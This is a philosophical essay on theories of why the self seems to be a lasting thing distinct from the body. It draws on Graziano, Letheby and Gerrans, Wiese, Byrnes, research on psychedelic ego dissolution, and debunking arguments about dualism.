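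The attention schema represents a relation between a person and an apple. Most relations have no weight or colour. The distance between two towns has neither, yet nobody thinks it is a spirit. People who believe in a soul believe in a thing that does the grasping, so they must also have come to think of the relation as a thing. The eye-beam studies suggest one way this might happen, because the brain represents a relation as a beam, as if it were a substance. These studies are indirect evidence about how people represent their own minds, though, since participants were looking at someone else's face.

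### Caricature or illusion?

Frankish, Dennett and Blackmore all say in their commentaries that Graziano's theory is a form of illusionism. He does not object to the label, but he prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion, for three reasons. People think of an illusion as a fault they would be better off without, whereas the attention schema is useful and usually works well. They also take the word "illusion" to mean that nothing is there, although attention is a real process in the brain. Finally, the word leads people to ask who is experiencing the illusion, while his theory is about how a brain comes to make claims.

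A caricature, by contrast, simplifies and distorts a real subject for a purpose. Graziano also compares people's idea of consciousness to a police sketch. Someone who searched for a flat man made of graphite would never find the suspect, but concluding that the sketch depicts nobody would be just as foolish.

"Caricature" is the better word for conveying that the model has a real subject, but it makes the model sound more inaccurate than the evidence shows. A caricature exaggerates features, whereas the attention schema, as Graziano usually describes it, just lacks detail. A police sketch is a closer comparison. The sketch is incomplete, but it doesn't depict the suspect as flat or made of graphite. Those are properties of the paper and pencil, and a detective who attributed them to the suspect would be misreading the sketch.

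The question of who is mistaken therefore remains even without the word "illusion". In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano and his colleagues answer that someone is there, and that this person is "slightly misled about his or her exact nature".

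## Why the self seems to be one lasting thing that runs the body

Graziano's attention schema represents a relation, but the self seems to be a thing that looks at an apple now, looked at other apples years ago, and can make the arm reach out. Three proposals explain why a brain would represent such a thing. All three start from the idea that a brain can often predict a jumble of events more easily by assuming they share a cause.

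### An owner for experiences

Separate areas of the visual cortex process colour, shape and motion, yet people see one red ball rolling. Psychologists call this joining of features binding. Binding sometimes fails, and someone shown a green circle and a blue square sees a blue circle and a green square.

In *Self unbound*, the philosophers Letheby and Gerrans (2017) explain that the brain binds features together into objects because this helps it predict the signals it receives. A fielder in a cricket match receives a flood of changing signals, which become much easier to predict if the brain assumes that there is a batter, a bat and a ball, each with its own colour, position and speed.

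Letheby and Gerrans argue that the brain deals with the organism's own states in the same way. Suppose a woman's stomach tightens as her boss walks in, and she remembers a missed deadline and starts to prepare an excuse. Different systems in her brain produce the tightening, the memory and the plan, but all three matter to the same organism. The brain can predict them together if it assumes a single lasting owner, who feels the tightening, missed the deadline and will have to explain it. On this account, the assumed owner is the self that people experience, which has the body, thinks the thoughts and seems to have been there all along.

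Experiments support part of this. The psychologists Sui and Humphreys found that people bind information together better when it concerns themselves, an effect they call self-binding. People remember more words that relate to themselves than words that don't, and more details of the moment they learned them. They also recognise their own face faster than a friend's or a stranger's, even upside down. They recognise a friend's face faster than a stranger's only when the faces are upright, so familiarity alone probably does not explain the effect.

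These results show that the brain gives special treatment to information about oneself, but not that it does so by representing an owner. The brain could group this information without representing whom it belongs to, just as a postal worker can keep one household's letters together without knowing who lives there.

Letheby and Gerrans base their claim that the brain represents a distinct owner on how the self seems. They say it seems to be a simple, indivisible substance that stays the same over time and is distinct from the thoughts, feelings and bodily states it has. They support this description with people's usual response to Derek Parfit's story of a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. They accept that some people who look inward may doubt the description.

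The comparison with ordinary objects also doesn't explain why the self seems indivisible and distinct from the body. A person who sees a ball does not experience it as something apart from its roundness and weight, and a ball can be cut in half. If the brain represented the self as it represents balls, the self should seem to last, but it should not seem indivisible or distinct from the body. The living body could itself serve as the owner of experiences, since it lasts for years and is present whenever the person feels or remembers anything. Perhaps a toothache, a memory of school and a plan for Friday have so little in common that an owner suited to all of them would have hardly any features of its own. That is a conjecture, but without something like it the theory explains only why people experience a lasting owner, not why this owner seems distinct from the body.

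Letheby and Gerrans think that the brain is wrong to assume a single owner. They compare the assumption to a doctor's guess that one disease causes a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. Sometimes the guess is right, but often several causes interact to produce the symptoms. They think the unity of a person's mental life also comes from several interacting causes, although treating it as the work of one thing is a useful shortcut.

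### An owner that attends

The philosopher Wanja Wiese combines this proposal with Graziano's theory of attention. Many things can make a signal salient, and the brain gives salient signals more precision. A bang is salient because it is sudden, the smell of toast is salient to someone hungry, and a letter may be salient because of who sent it.

Wiese (2019), in *Explaining the Enduring Intuition of Substantiality*, proposes that the brain keeps a model of its own changing estimates of precision, which helps it control attention. This model represents how salient various features, objects and processes are, and binds the different kinds of salience together under more general ones, forming what Wiese calls a "salience object". The brain represents this object as the cause of widespread changes in precision. People experience the object as themselves directing their attention ("I attend, I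 am") because the representation is transparent.

This suggests how a relation could come to seem like a thing, which Graziano's theory left unclear. At a party, a man's attention may shift from a friend's story to the sound of his own name across the room, and then to his empty glass. A simple explanation is that a single attender causes both shifts. The self in this explanation acts, whereas in Letheby and Gerrans's account it is mainly an owner.

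Wiese's proposal is a theoretical sketch, and no experiment has yet shown that brains represent such an object. It may also have the same problem as Graziano's theory, because leaving weight and size out of a model of salience does not make the model depict something weightless.

### The Active Self

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brains learn, proposed a third explanation in 2024 and revised it in January 2026. He begins with how different things surprise a brain that makes predictions. A rock soon stops surprising people as they turn it over in their hands. The flicker of an untuned television stays unpredictable in detail, but people quickly stop caring about the details. A live mouse keeps surprising people and holding their attention.

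Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to expect this kind of surprise and treats it as a property of the mouse, much as it treats whiteness as a property of a shirt. People then experience the mouse as animate. Often the brain can predict the outcome of the surprising behaviour but not the steps towards it. An onlooker cannot say exactly how a man will move his hand towards a mug of coffee, but can be fairly sure that he will drink. In such cases, the brain represents the creature as wanting something.

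A child's brain then finds the same pattern in itself. The appealing idea of a biscuit on a high shelf comes to mind, and the brain starts searching for ways to reach it. The child cannot predict which plan will come up, only that it will be a plan for getting the biscuit. The brain therefore represents something inside the child that wants the biscuit and works out how to get it. Byrnes calls this the Active Self.

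The Active Self is narrower than the whole person. When people flinch or blurt something out, they do not usually feel that they decided to, although the same brain produced the action. Similarly, a man trying to give up smoking may say that a craving got the better of him, as if it had come from outside. Byrnes thinks people count a desire as their own when they would be glad to think of themselves as having it, because the brain plans more thoroughly towards goals of that kind.

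If this is right, the brain divides the person into an agent that decides and a body whose reflexes and cravings the agent has to manage. This is close to the idea of the self as the body's driver. This division may also explain why people treat hunger as more bodily than love, which Graziano's theory has trouble explaining. People may think of hunger as something the body does to them. They don't choose love either, but most are glad to be someone who loves, so they may count love as part of themselves.

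Byrnes thinks this model is accurate about the brain in several respects. People do make decisions in their heads and plan towards goals. Voluntary and involuntary actions also differ in the brain, which he connects with how brains learn from reward. But he thinks nothing in the brain corresponds to the agent itself, which the model represents as the source of its own decisions, with no earlier cause determining them.

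According to Byrnes, the model represents the agent as unpredictable in itself, not just hard for the person to predict. A model that merely left out neurons would be compatible with their existence. But this model implies that nothing settles the agent's decisions beforehand, so it is incompatible with any mechanism that would settle them. Someone who relies on it will feel that a description of neurons must have missed the person who decides. Byrnes's account therefore places the error in the model itself, whereas accounts based on missing detail have to place it in what people infer from the model.

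The evidence for this step is weak, however. Byrnes argues from how free will seems to people and from what a learning system of this kind ought to build. He reports no experiment that distinguishes his explanation from a simpler one, that people do not know what causes their decisions and mistake their ignorance for an absence of causes. Even if the agent were uncaused, it could still be physical. Many physicists think that nothing determines when a radioactive atom will decay, and they still consider the atom physical.

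A reader objected to Byrnes's theory, arguing that surprise cannot explain why things seem alive. The reader thought people start with a ready-made template of a mind, which includes goals, emotions and beliefs, and apply it to animals. Byrnes replied that people see a cockroach as alive and wanting to hide without attributing emotions or beliefs to it. His reply shows that people do not always apply the whole template, but they might still apply a simpler version. If so, the Active Self would be what intuitive psychology produces when people apply it to themselves, and Byrnes's theory would be closer to Bloom and Berent's than it first appears.

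Byrnes also suggests that the agent seems to have a location because people expect whatever moves a thing to be touching it, so they place the cause of the body's movements inside the body. He thinks they learn from their culture to place it in the head, and notes that the Roman poet Lucretius put the mind in the middle of the chest. In the interviews by Bertossa and colleagues, blind participants also located themselves inside the head, which counts against the assumption that the self seems to be there because the eyes are.

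### People who do not find a driver

Byrnes originally called the agent a "homunculus", meaning a little man. He wrote that in some respects his body felt like a thing the homunculus operated, though in others the two felt more intimately connected. One reader was astonished, having assumed that such descriptions were only metaphors. Another looked for the agent in the moment between weighing options and acting on one, and usually found nothing. A third felt more separate from the body than Byrnes had described. For this reader, "I" referred to something in the mind, and the body was something a person has but could do without, as in films where two people swap bodies.

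Byrnes deleted the passage about operating his body. When he revised the work in 2026, he replaced "homunculus" with "Active Self" because he had come to think he had underestimated how much people's conceptions of themselves differ.

The evidence for these differences is a handful of readers' comments rather than a survey, and people with similar experiences may describe them differently. A woman who says that she steers her body and a man who says that he just walks may feel much the same when they walk. But if the differences are real, nobody can find out what the human self-model contains by examining only their own mind. This problem affects Letheby and Gerrans's account of an indivisible owner and Descartes's observation that his mind had no parts. Byrnes suspects that most philosophers who write about consciousness have the same kind of self-model, which would make their agreement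 weaker evidence.

Differences between people would also make the hypothesis easier to test. People who feel like drivers should be more inclined to believe that the mind is distinct from the body. The nearest existing evidence does not support this prediction, since the circles that people chose in Hoogeveen and colleagues' study did not predict how dualist their answers about the dead grandmother were. But a pair of circles is a crude measure of the feeling of running a body, and the questions about the grandmother concerned survival rather than whether mind and body are distinct. A closer test would compare how strongly people feel like drivers with whether they think the driver and the body are two things.

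If some people with no sense of a self running the body turned out to be dualists, their dualism would have to come from something else, such as the two ways of predicting people or what they learned at church. The self-model hypothesis would then explain dualism in only some people.

### When the owner fades

If the sense of being an owner comes from an assumption the brain makes, as some theories hold, it should weaken when the brain stops making that assumption. Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD can have roughly this effect, which researchers call ego dissolution. People often report that their sense of being an "I", distinct from the rest of the world, weakened or disappeared.

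Letheby and Gerrans explain this as a breakdown of binding. In milder cases, people notice things that would normally seem too unimportant to hold their attention, and they can look calmly at fears that would normally upset them. They know that they are having the experience, but it no longer seems to belong to anyone in particular. In stronger cases, they lose the sense of where the body ends or of owning their thoughts. In 1955, the psychiatrist Charles Savage observed that LSD usually changed the sense of the body before the sense of the mental self, and sometimes changed only the sense of the body. We would expect a pattern like this if the brain binds the body and the life story to the owner at different levels.

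Brain scans have given less consistent results. In one study, psilocybin reduced activity and weakened connections within the default mode network, a set of regions active when people daydream or think about themselves. A change in the electrical rhythms of the posterior cingulate cortex, one of the network's hubs, was associated with higher ratings of ego dissolution. A later psilocybin study instead linked ego dissolution to a breakdown in the salience network, which helps select what matters to the organism. Another study found that LSD affected both networks.

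Letheby and Gerrans suggest that the default mode network supports the self of a person's life story, that the salience network supports the embodied self, and that the studies captured the loss of different parts of the self. Since they proposed this after seeing the results, it needs a new test, and they suggest one: disruption of each network should accompany loss of the corresponding aspect of the self. Millière (2017), in *Looking for the Self*, urges caution about using such scans to find the brain basis of the self. He notes that three classes of drug, which act on different receptors, can all produce ego dissolution.

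The questionnaires cannot yet support such a fine distinction. The Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which Nour and colleagues validated in *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics* (2016), asks people to rate eight statements from 0 to 100. *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, a philosophical critique, objects that such research leaves "self" undefined. According to *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, "ego dissolution" can refer to losing self-reflective thought, the sense of being distinct from other people and the world, the sense of having a body, or awareness of one's life story.

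None of these is the loss of a feeling of being distinct from one's own body. A man who feels that he has merged with the sea and the sky has lost a boundary around his whole person, but he may or may not have previously felt divided, within that boundary, into a self and the body it drives. Ego dissolution is therefore good evidence that the sense of being a bounded self can come and go, but weaker evidence about the sense of being a driver.

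Depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves, comes closer to that sense. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization* (Tolchinsky, Levin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report from the clinical literature by a patient who had been typing while talking to the boss on the phone. The patient "saw the words come out of my hands" and had no idea what was going on. The feeling of ownership vanished while the action went on, as in Metzinger's examples of a leg or a thought that no longer feels like one's own.

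So far this fits Letheby and Gerrans's account, but the patient still described an owner, to whom the moving hands looked foreign. When binding weakens in this way, the self seems cut off from what it used to own, which may make people feel more separate from their bodies. Letheby and Gerrans hold that even strong drug experiences never destroy the self-model entirely, and they could say that part of it survives here too. But then the brain can keep representing an owner after much of what the owner was supposed to hold together has separated.

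Detachment and dissolution may also be stages of one process. *The ego in psychedelic drug action* describes how people who had taken mescaline could go from feeling alienated from their own person to losing their sense of self and feeling united with the cosmos. On this view, people with depersonalisation still feel like onlookers because the process has stopped partway.

Tolchinsky and colleagues focus more on why the self seems to last. They regard the self as a process that links one moment to the next. They define temporal depth as how far back a creature can recall and how far ahead it can plan, and propose that people have dissociative experiences, such as depersonalisation, when this depth collapses. They think trauma, panic, epilepsy, cannabis and ketamine can all lead to these experiences by causing this collapse.

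The evidence for this theoretical model is correlational. Tolchinsky and colleagues know of no harmless way to reduce people's temporal depth alone. Researchers can temporarily switch off parts of a macaque's frontal cortex by cooling them, but they can't reliably tell whether a macaque feels detached from itself. The model also has to explain why a pianist absorbed in a piece may lose track of past and future without her hands feeling foreign. Even if it succeeds, it explains only why a self seems to continue through time, as a living body also does, and not why the self seems to own that body.

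Experienced meditators provide more evidence, since one aim of Buddhist meditation is to recognise that there is no individual self. Letheby and Gerrans cite studies in which meditators received feedback about their own brain activity. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the experience of being caught up in a train of thought, and other studies have found that meditation reduces activity there. These measurements concern getting caught up in one's thoughts, which is only part of feeling like a self.

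The evidence that the sense of an agent can disappear permanently comes from people's own reports. Byrnes describes people who report a lasting "awakening", after which they no longer find an Active Self in their experience. Many say their awareness no longer seems to be in the head, but anywhere or nowhere. If they still plan and act normally, a brain can make decisions without representing a decider. But Metzinger's doubts about meditators' reports apply here too.

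### Does losing the self make people less dualist?

If the feeling of being a distinct owner is an important source of dualism, people who have felt it vanish should find dualism less convincing. Letheby and Gerrans give a reason to expect this. Like Metzinger, they think psychedelics make the self-model opaque, so that people discover their sense of being a solid self was only one more experience. Several studies have measured people's beliefs about mind and matter before and after they took psychedelics, and none shows the expected fall in dualism.

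Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Their beliefs had shifted away from physicalism by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Among people who had never taken a psychedelic before, the shifts were 0.53 and 0.73. Agreement that mind and body are separate realms also rose. People who began as firm materialists often moved to dualism or to no clear position, but 37% of those who began as firm dualists also moved to a mixed position or none.

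Timmermann and colleagues found a similar shift in a trial with 59 depressed patients. The shift was 0.45 in the half who received two full doses of psilocybin and 0.2 in those who took the antidepressant escitalopram, a difference that was barely significant on a one-tailed test. Patients can also usually tell whether they have had a full dose of a psychedelic, and may expect it to change their outlook.

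The survey results suggest that other people contributed to the change. Timmermann and colleagues found that the best predictor was how emotionally in tune people had felt with others at the ceremony, especially if they tended to conform to their peers. Participants may have picked up the beliefs of those around them. The content of the experience could also favour dualism for reasons unrelated to the sense of self. As Sjöstedt-Hughes points out in *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, people on psychedelics report past lives, journeys outside the body and meetings with bodiless beings, all of which imply that a mind can exist apart from a body.

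Surveys that ask people to look back on psychedelic experiences report large changes in belief. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, surveyed 1,606 people. The share who thought insects were conscious rose from 33% before the experience to 57% after it, by their own account. Another survey by Nayak's team found increases in dualism too. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* reports increased belief that the mind is immaterial and works with the brain to produce behaviour. But Nayak's team had advertised that survey as a study of belief change, so people whose beliefs had stayed the same had little reason to take part.

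To avoid this problem, Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, recruited people who already planned to take psilocybin, using an advertisement that did not mention beliefs. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with the statement that mind and the physical are "completely distinct and separate aspects of primary reality". Among the 623 who answered every time, the average was −0.56 beforehand, −0.49 two to four weeks after the experience, and −0.67 after two to three months. Neither change was reliable. Average agreement with materialism also barely changed, from −1.07 to −1.05.

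This is the best test so far of whether psilocybin changes dualist beliefs, and it suggests that psilocybin does not change them on average. But the comparison includes only about 8% of the nearly 8,000 people who answered the first questionnaire. An average can also hide people whose beliefs moved in opposite directions, as happened with some of Timmermann and colleagues' participants.

Other answers in the same study did change. Among 255 people asked about the minds of various things, average agreement that some insects can be conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and agreement about plants rose from 0.64 to 0.95. People became more willing to attribute minds to other things without becoming more dualist. This counts slightly against the idea that dualism comes from intuitive psychology, although deciding that a plant is conscious is different from working out what it believes or wants.

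Psychedelic use may also show what people conclude when the boundary around the self dissolves. Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, asked 701 people who had taken psychedelics to rate 42 statements about reality. The answers fell into two main groups, which the researchers labelled idealism and materialism, and dualism did not form a group of its own. More frequent users tended to agree somewhat more with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. The survey cannot show whether the drug use or the belief came first. But a person who no longer feels divided from the world could well conclude that everything is mind, and so give up dualism without coming any closer to thinking that the self is a physical organism.

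None of these results refutes Letheby and Gerrans, Wiese or Byrnes, because the questionnaires were mostly about what reality is made of. Their theories concern why the self seems to be a distinct thing that owns and runs a body, and a person could stop feeling like such a thing while still thinking that consciousness is non-physical. Timmermann and colleagues included one more relevant statement, "My 'self' is entirely a construction of my brain." People who leaned towards physicalism were somewhat more likely to agree with it, but the link was too weak for the researchers to count it in their main score. A better test would measure, in the same people before and after, how strongly they feel that they run their bodies and whether they believe that they are separate from them, then check whether those who lost the feeling also gave up the belief.

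## Whether explaining the belief shows that it is false

Suppose researchers proved that people feel separate from their bodies because of a self-model. Someone might conclude that nobody is separate from their body. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it uses the origin of a belief to discredit the belief.

*Debunking Arguments*, a paper about religious belief, borrows a general form of the debunking argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane. It holds that a belief is unjustified if the process behind it would have produced it whether or not it was true. One example is how people detect other creatures. An animal that mistakes the wind for a predator wastes only a little energy, but one that misses a real predator may die. Evolution should therefore favour brains that are too quick to detect someone nearby, and some researchers think such false alarms are part of why people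 came to believe in gods.

For the self-model, the argument runs as follows:

1. People believe that they are separate from their bodies because of their self-model.
2. The self-model would lead them to believe this whether or not it was true.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
4. Therefore, people's belief that they are separate from their bodies is no evidence that they are.

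### Where the argument could fail

The evidence for premise 1 is incomplete, because a self-model can leave out the brain without depicting a self that has no brain. The philosopher François Kammerer raised a similar objection to the attention schema theory. Graziano (2019) answers with a comparison in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*. When someone taps a person on the shoulder, the brain's model of the touch includes its place and pressure but nothing about taste. People do not experience the tap as bland or wonder how it tastes, because taste is irrelevant to it. Graziano thinks people find weight and hardness irrelevant to experience in the same way, which may explain why nobody tries to weigh a pain. But people do not conclude that the finger has no taste, and by the same reasoning they should not conclude that whatever feels the pain has no weight.

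Premise 1 would also be false if people believed in a separate self mainly for the reasons that Berent or Mazor gives. But a clash between two ways of predicting people, or a wish to seem kind, could also lead people to believe in souls whether or not there were any, so a critic could put either cause in place of the self-model and keep the rest of the argument. To defend the belief, the believer would need a better source for it, such as a sound philosophical proof.

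Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "separate" means. The self-model is fairly sensitive to location, since people who walk across a room feel that they have moved. A woman's feeling that she is in the kitchen is good evidence that she is there, even though an out-of-body experience could mislead her. But no sense organ detects what the self is made of or whether it could outlast the body, so the self-model has no obvious way to track the truth about either.

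A believer could still reject premise 2. *Debunking Arguments* describes a common reply to such arguments against religious belief, that God may have guided evolution so that people would believe in God. Someone could likewise hold that God gave people a self-model that depicts them as souls because they are souls. Neuroscience cannot rule this out, but the mere possibility does not restore the belief as evidence for souls. If a fuel gauge is stuck at "full", someone may have jammed it there after filling the tank, but a driver with no reason to think so should not rely on the gauge.

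Premise 3 is hard to apply to claims about what is necessary or possible. Seven plus five must equal twelve, so it makes little sense to ask what people would believe if it didn't. Explaining how the brain adds would not cast doubt on arithmetic, and an argument that implied otherwise would be faulty. In *Undefeated dualism*, Bogardus (2012) finds this fault in some arguments against dualist intuitions, which would undermine far too many other beliefs if they worked. The claim that a mind could exist without a body may, like claims of arithmetic, be necessarily true or necessarily false. If so, the debunker needs a more careful premise.

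### Losing evidence and finding evidence against

The debunking argument is meant to be an undercutting defeater for the belief that the mind is separate from the body. An undercutting defeater takes away a reason for holding a belief, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. Suppose a witness says that she saw a certain man at the station. If it turns out that she was not wearing her glasses, her statement loses its value, but he may still have been there. A film that shows him in another city at the time is evidence that he was not.

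Probability makes the difference clearer. Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that people are separate from their bodies, before taking into account that people believe they are. The odds are 3 to 7. If people are twice as likely to hold this belief when it is true as when it is false, the fact that they hold it raises the odds to 6 to 7, or a chance of about 46%. If the self-model makes them equally likely to hold it either way, the chance stays at 30%. Someone who had counted the belief as evidence should therefore lower their estimate from 46% to 30%, not to zero.

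This would be a serious loss for a person whose only reason for dualism is that it seems true. Bogardus argues that the way things seem gives people a reason to be dualists until something defeats it. Even David Papineau, a physicalist, writes that "we find it almost impossible to free ourselves from the dualist thought". Bogardus examines several proposed undercutting defeaters and rejects them all, some because they lack the empirical evidence they require. By his test, a discovery undercuts a belief only if it obliges people to become less confident in it. Proof of premises 1 and 2 would pass that test, but nobody has yet supplied it.

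Metzinger accepts that the argument can only undercut belief in souls. He says that souls would remain logically possible even if scientists explained every out-of-body experience as an unusual self-model and he were right about how people came to believe in souls. Science and philosophy would no longer need the concept, however, because it would not help to explain anything. Graziano's story about Bob, who describes his arm with his eyes closed, illustrates the point. A mystical scholar suggests that Bob has an invisible arm of ghost essence that moves much as the physical one does. Nobody can disprove this, but the physical arm already explains what Bob reports. A dualist will answer that the soul, unlike the ghost arm, is needed as an explanation, because physical science has yet to explain experience.

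Evidence against separation has to come from elsewhere, and there is a good deal of it. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, begins with Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived a metal rod going through his brain but whose personality changed radically. Tumours, surgery, anaesthetics and antidepressants also alter people's minds by altering their brains. This is strong evidence against the belief that a mind could carry on without a brain, but weaker evidence against the belief that experience is non-physical, because some dualists think experience is a non-physical property of the brain and can accept that it ends when the brain dies.

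### The meta-problem of consciousness

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why and how brain processes give rise to experience. The philosopher David Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, sets the related task of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. Saying that consciousness is puzzling or could not be physical is a behaviour, so neuroscience should be able to explain it as it explains other behaviour. Philosophers used this strategy long before it had a name. Kant, for example, blamed a "transcendental illusion" for the intuition that the self is a simple substance.

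Chalmers expects a solution to narrow the choice of theories without removing the hard problem. If some process in the brain is the basis of consciousness, it should help explain what people say about consciousness. He applies this test to integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system integrates its information. According to the theory, a simulation of a person could say all the same things with no integrated information. Integration therefore seems to play no essential part in explaining what people say, which gives some reason to doubt that it is the basis of consciousness.

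Chalmers also considers a debunking argument against belief in consciousness itself. Part of his reply is that an explanation can leave out something it depends on. A neuroscientist could explain a man's belief that there is a table in front of him by describing only his brain, even though the table caused the belief. Consciousness might likewise cause people's beliefs about it, even if a full account of the brain never mentioned it. Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains, because if the explanation would work just as well without consciousness, it seems lucky that the beliefs are true.

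Frankish (2019) asks what could justify continued confidence in consciousness once scientists had explained away every intuition about it. Chalmers answers that people obviously feel pain, and that this is more certain than any theory that denies it. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that this answer fails because its defenders cannot show that the claim about pain has the support they need. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem will help at all. Every main position on the hard problem can explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and White sees no way to decide which explanation is right.

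Assessing the belief in a separate self does not require solving the hard problem of consciousness first. Chalmers points out that the hard problem arises from the mere fact that people have experiences, whatever else they believe about them. So even if nobody can explain pain, a misleading self-model could still be why people think they could outlive their bodies. The fact that pain obviously exists does not support that belief, since it is not obvious in the same way that anyone could exist without a body.

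### From a feeling to a report

Graziano thinks most theories of consciousness try to explain how neurons produce a feeling (Arrow A) but seldom explain how the feeling then acts on neurons (Arrow B). When Bob says he is experiencing an apple, neurons control the muscles he speaks with. If the experience is something over and above the neurons, it has to make particular neurons fire in a pattern that represents it for Bob to think or talk about it. Light does this through receptors in the eye, but nobody has found receptors for experience. Without them, Bob would say he was conscious for reasons unrelated to his being conscious. Even with them, he would know his experience only through a simplified model, which might be inaccurate.

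Graziano directs this argument at nearly every theory in the field, but it is a problem only for those that treat feelings as non-physical. If a feeling is a process in the brain, it can affect other neurons in the ordinary way. Graziano insists that neurons would have to respond to the feeling itself and not to the physical process behind it, but a physicalist denies that the feeling and the process are two different things.

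Arrow B is a detailed version of an old objection to dualism. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who corresponded with Descartes, could not see how a mind and a body could act on each other. Mørch gives the modern form of the objection. When a man moves his arm out of a painful position, nerves carry signals from the arm to the brain and back to the muscles. If these physical causes are enough to move the arm, there is nothing left for a non-physical pain to cause.

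Some dualists say that the physical causes are not enough and that the mind has effects of its own. They can answer Elisabeth's objection with Hume's observation that people never perceive what binds a cause to its effect, even when both are physical. Physiology is a bigger obstacle, because researchers have found no sign of non-physical forces in the brain or body, although they have not traced every event there. Some dualists propose that the mind selects among outcomes that quantum physics leaves open. But quantum physics predicts how often each outcome will occur across large numbers of particles, so the mind may have little left to select at the scale of a neuron.

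Some physicalists do not think that causation refutes dualism. Lycan, a materialist, admits in *Giving Dualism its Due* that the standard objections to dualism are not very convincing. *Explaining Causal Closure*, also by a physicalist, argues that those who want to reduce the mind to the physical must give up all causal arguments against dualism.

If a soul acts on the brain, premise 2 of the debunking argument could be false, because people's belief in the soul could depend on its existence, as belief in a table depends on the table. But this reply commits the dualist to a risky prediction: somewhere in the brain, neurons fire when physical causes alone would not have made them fire.

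Other dualists avoid that prediction by accepting that experience has no physical effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. On this view, pain never makes anyone cry out, and consciousness never makes anyone write about it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, objects that Chalmers's own papers would then "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle". *In Defence of Interactionism*, a dualist thesis, also finds it incredible that experience could make no difference to whether people's judgments about it are justified. A dualist could also say that a pain and a brain process are each enough to move the arm, but would then have to explain why the two always coincide.

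### Knowing experience directly

Chalmers has an answer for dualists whose view does not allow experience to cause anything. He argues that people know their experiences by direct acquaintance. When someone in pain thinks "it feels like this", the pain is part of the thought, so it can justify the thought without causing it. On this view, people do not learn about their pain from a model that might be wrong, and explaining how the brain produces the words does not undermine their knowledge.

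Graziano's question still applies to what people say about acquaintance. If acquaintance makes no difference to any neuron, it makes no difference to what people say or write about it, including their arguments for it. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) treats acquaintance as the key to understanding consciousness, but states that it is unclear how people's acquaintance with their experience can supply data for a theory.

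Even if Chalmers is right, acquaintance protects only some beliefs. Through acquaintance, a woman might be sure that she is in pain, but she could hardly be sure that she would go on feeling things after her brain had stopped, because she is not in that situation. Nor could she be sure that the pain is non-physical, unless acquaintance with a pain reveals everything about what a pain is. Some dualists think it does. As Mørch explains their reasoning, the nature of an experience consists in what it is like to have it, and people have direct access to that. Descartes's most famous argument for the separate self needs a similar claim about the self.

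### Imagining oneself without a body

Descartes could conceive of himself without a body, and he inferred from this that God could make him exist without one. Nothing can exist without itself, so if he could exist without his body, he and his body would have to be two things.

The self-model hypothesis casts doubt on the step from conceiving of a self without a brain to concluding that one is possible. If the brain represents the self without representing the brain, people will find it easy to imagine a self without a brain, whether or not such a self could exist. Metzinger sees the same mistake in people who have had an out-of-body experience. They seemed to exist apart from their bodies so vividly that they believe doing so is really possible, or even that it happened.

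Defenders of the argument accept that some imaginable things are impossible. In Mørch's example, someone who has never studied geometry can imagine a triangle whose angles do not add up to 180 degrees, though no such triangle is possible in flat space. Only people who think of triangles in terms of their real nature can rely on what they find conceivable to judge what is possible. Antoine Arnauld raised a related doubt in Descartes's lifetime. As Bogardus puts it, Arnauld suspected that Descartes had merely failed to see that a bodiless existence was impossible, and had mistaken this for seeing that it was possible.

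Bogardus thinks such intuitions deserve more trust. People often say they can imagine water that is not H₂O, which is impossible, since water is H₂O. On his view, they have imagined a watery liquid with a different chemistry, which is possible, and their mistake is in how they describe it, not in their intuition about what is possible.

But the same explanation can count against Descartes. A person who imagines having no body may only be imagining an experience in which no body appears. People have such experiences when they feel like a mere point near the ceiling while lying in bed with a body and a working brain. Imagining such an experience therefore does not show that anyone could exist without a body.

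This objection works better for the self than for pain. If Strawson is right that seeming to be in pain is already being in pain, nobody can imagine the appearance of pain without the pain. But seeming to have no body is plainly different from having none. Descartes could answer that he grasped what he essentially is, rather than picturing a scene. The argument then depends on whether he did grasp it. Phantom limbs and out-of-body experiences give some reason to doubt that he did, because they show that at least part of what people take themselves to be comes from a fallible model.

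Even if the argument worked, it would offer little hope of survival. Something can be possible in principle but contrary to the laws of nature, like travelling faster than light. Mørch notes that a dualist can accept that a bodiless mind is possible in principle but hold that the actual laws never allow one.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

Graziano holds that every model in the brain is inaccurate. Scientists think with their brains, so on his view their model of the brain must be inaccurate too, and a critic may ask why anyone should believe his theory.

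An inaccurate model can still be right about a great deal, and scientists can check one model against another and against measurements. In Graziano's story, a scientist measures Bob's arm to check Bob's description of it, then watches the arm move while Bob reports where it is. The scientist's eyesight is also imperfect, but it is unlikely to go wrong in the same way as Bob's sense of his arm. Other people can repeat the measurement, or a camera can record it. Newton similarly needed a prism to correct the impression that white light is pure.

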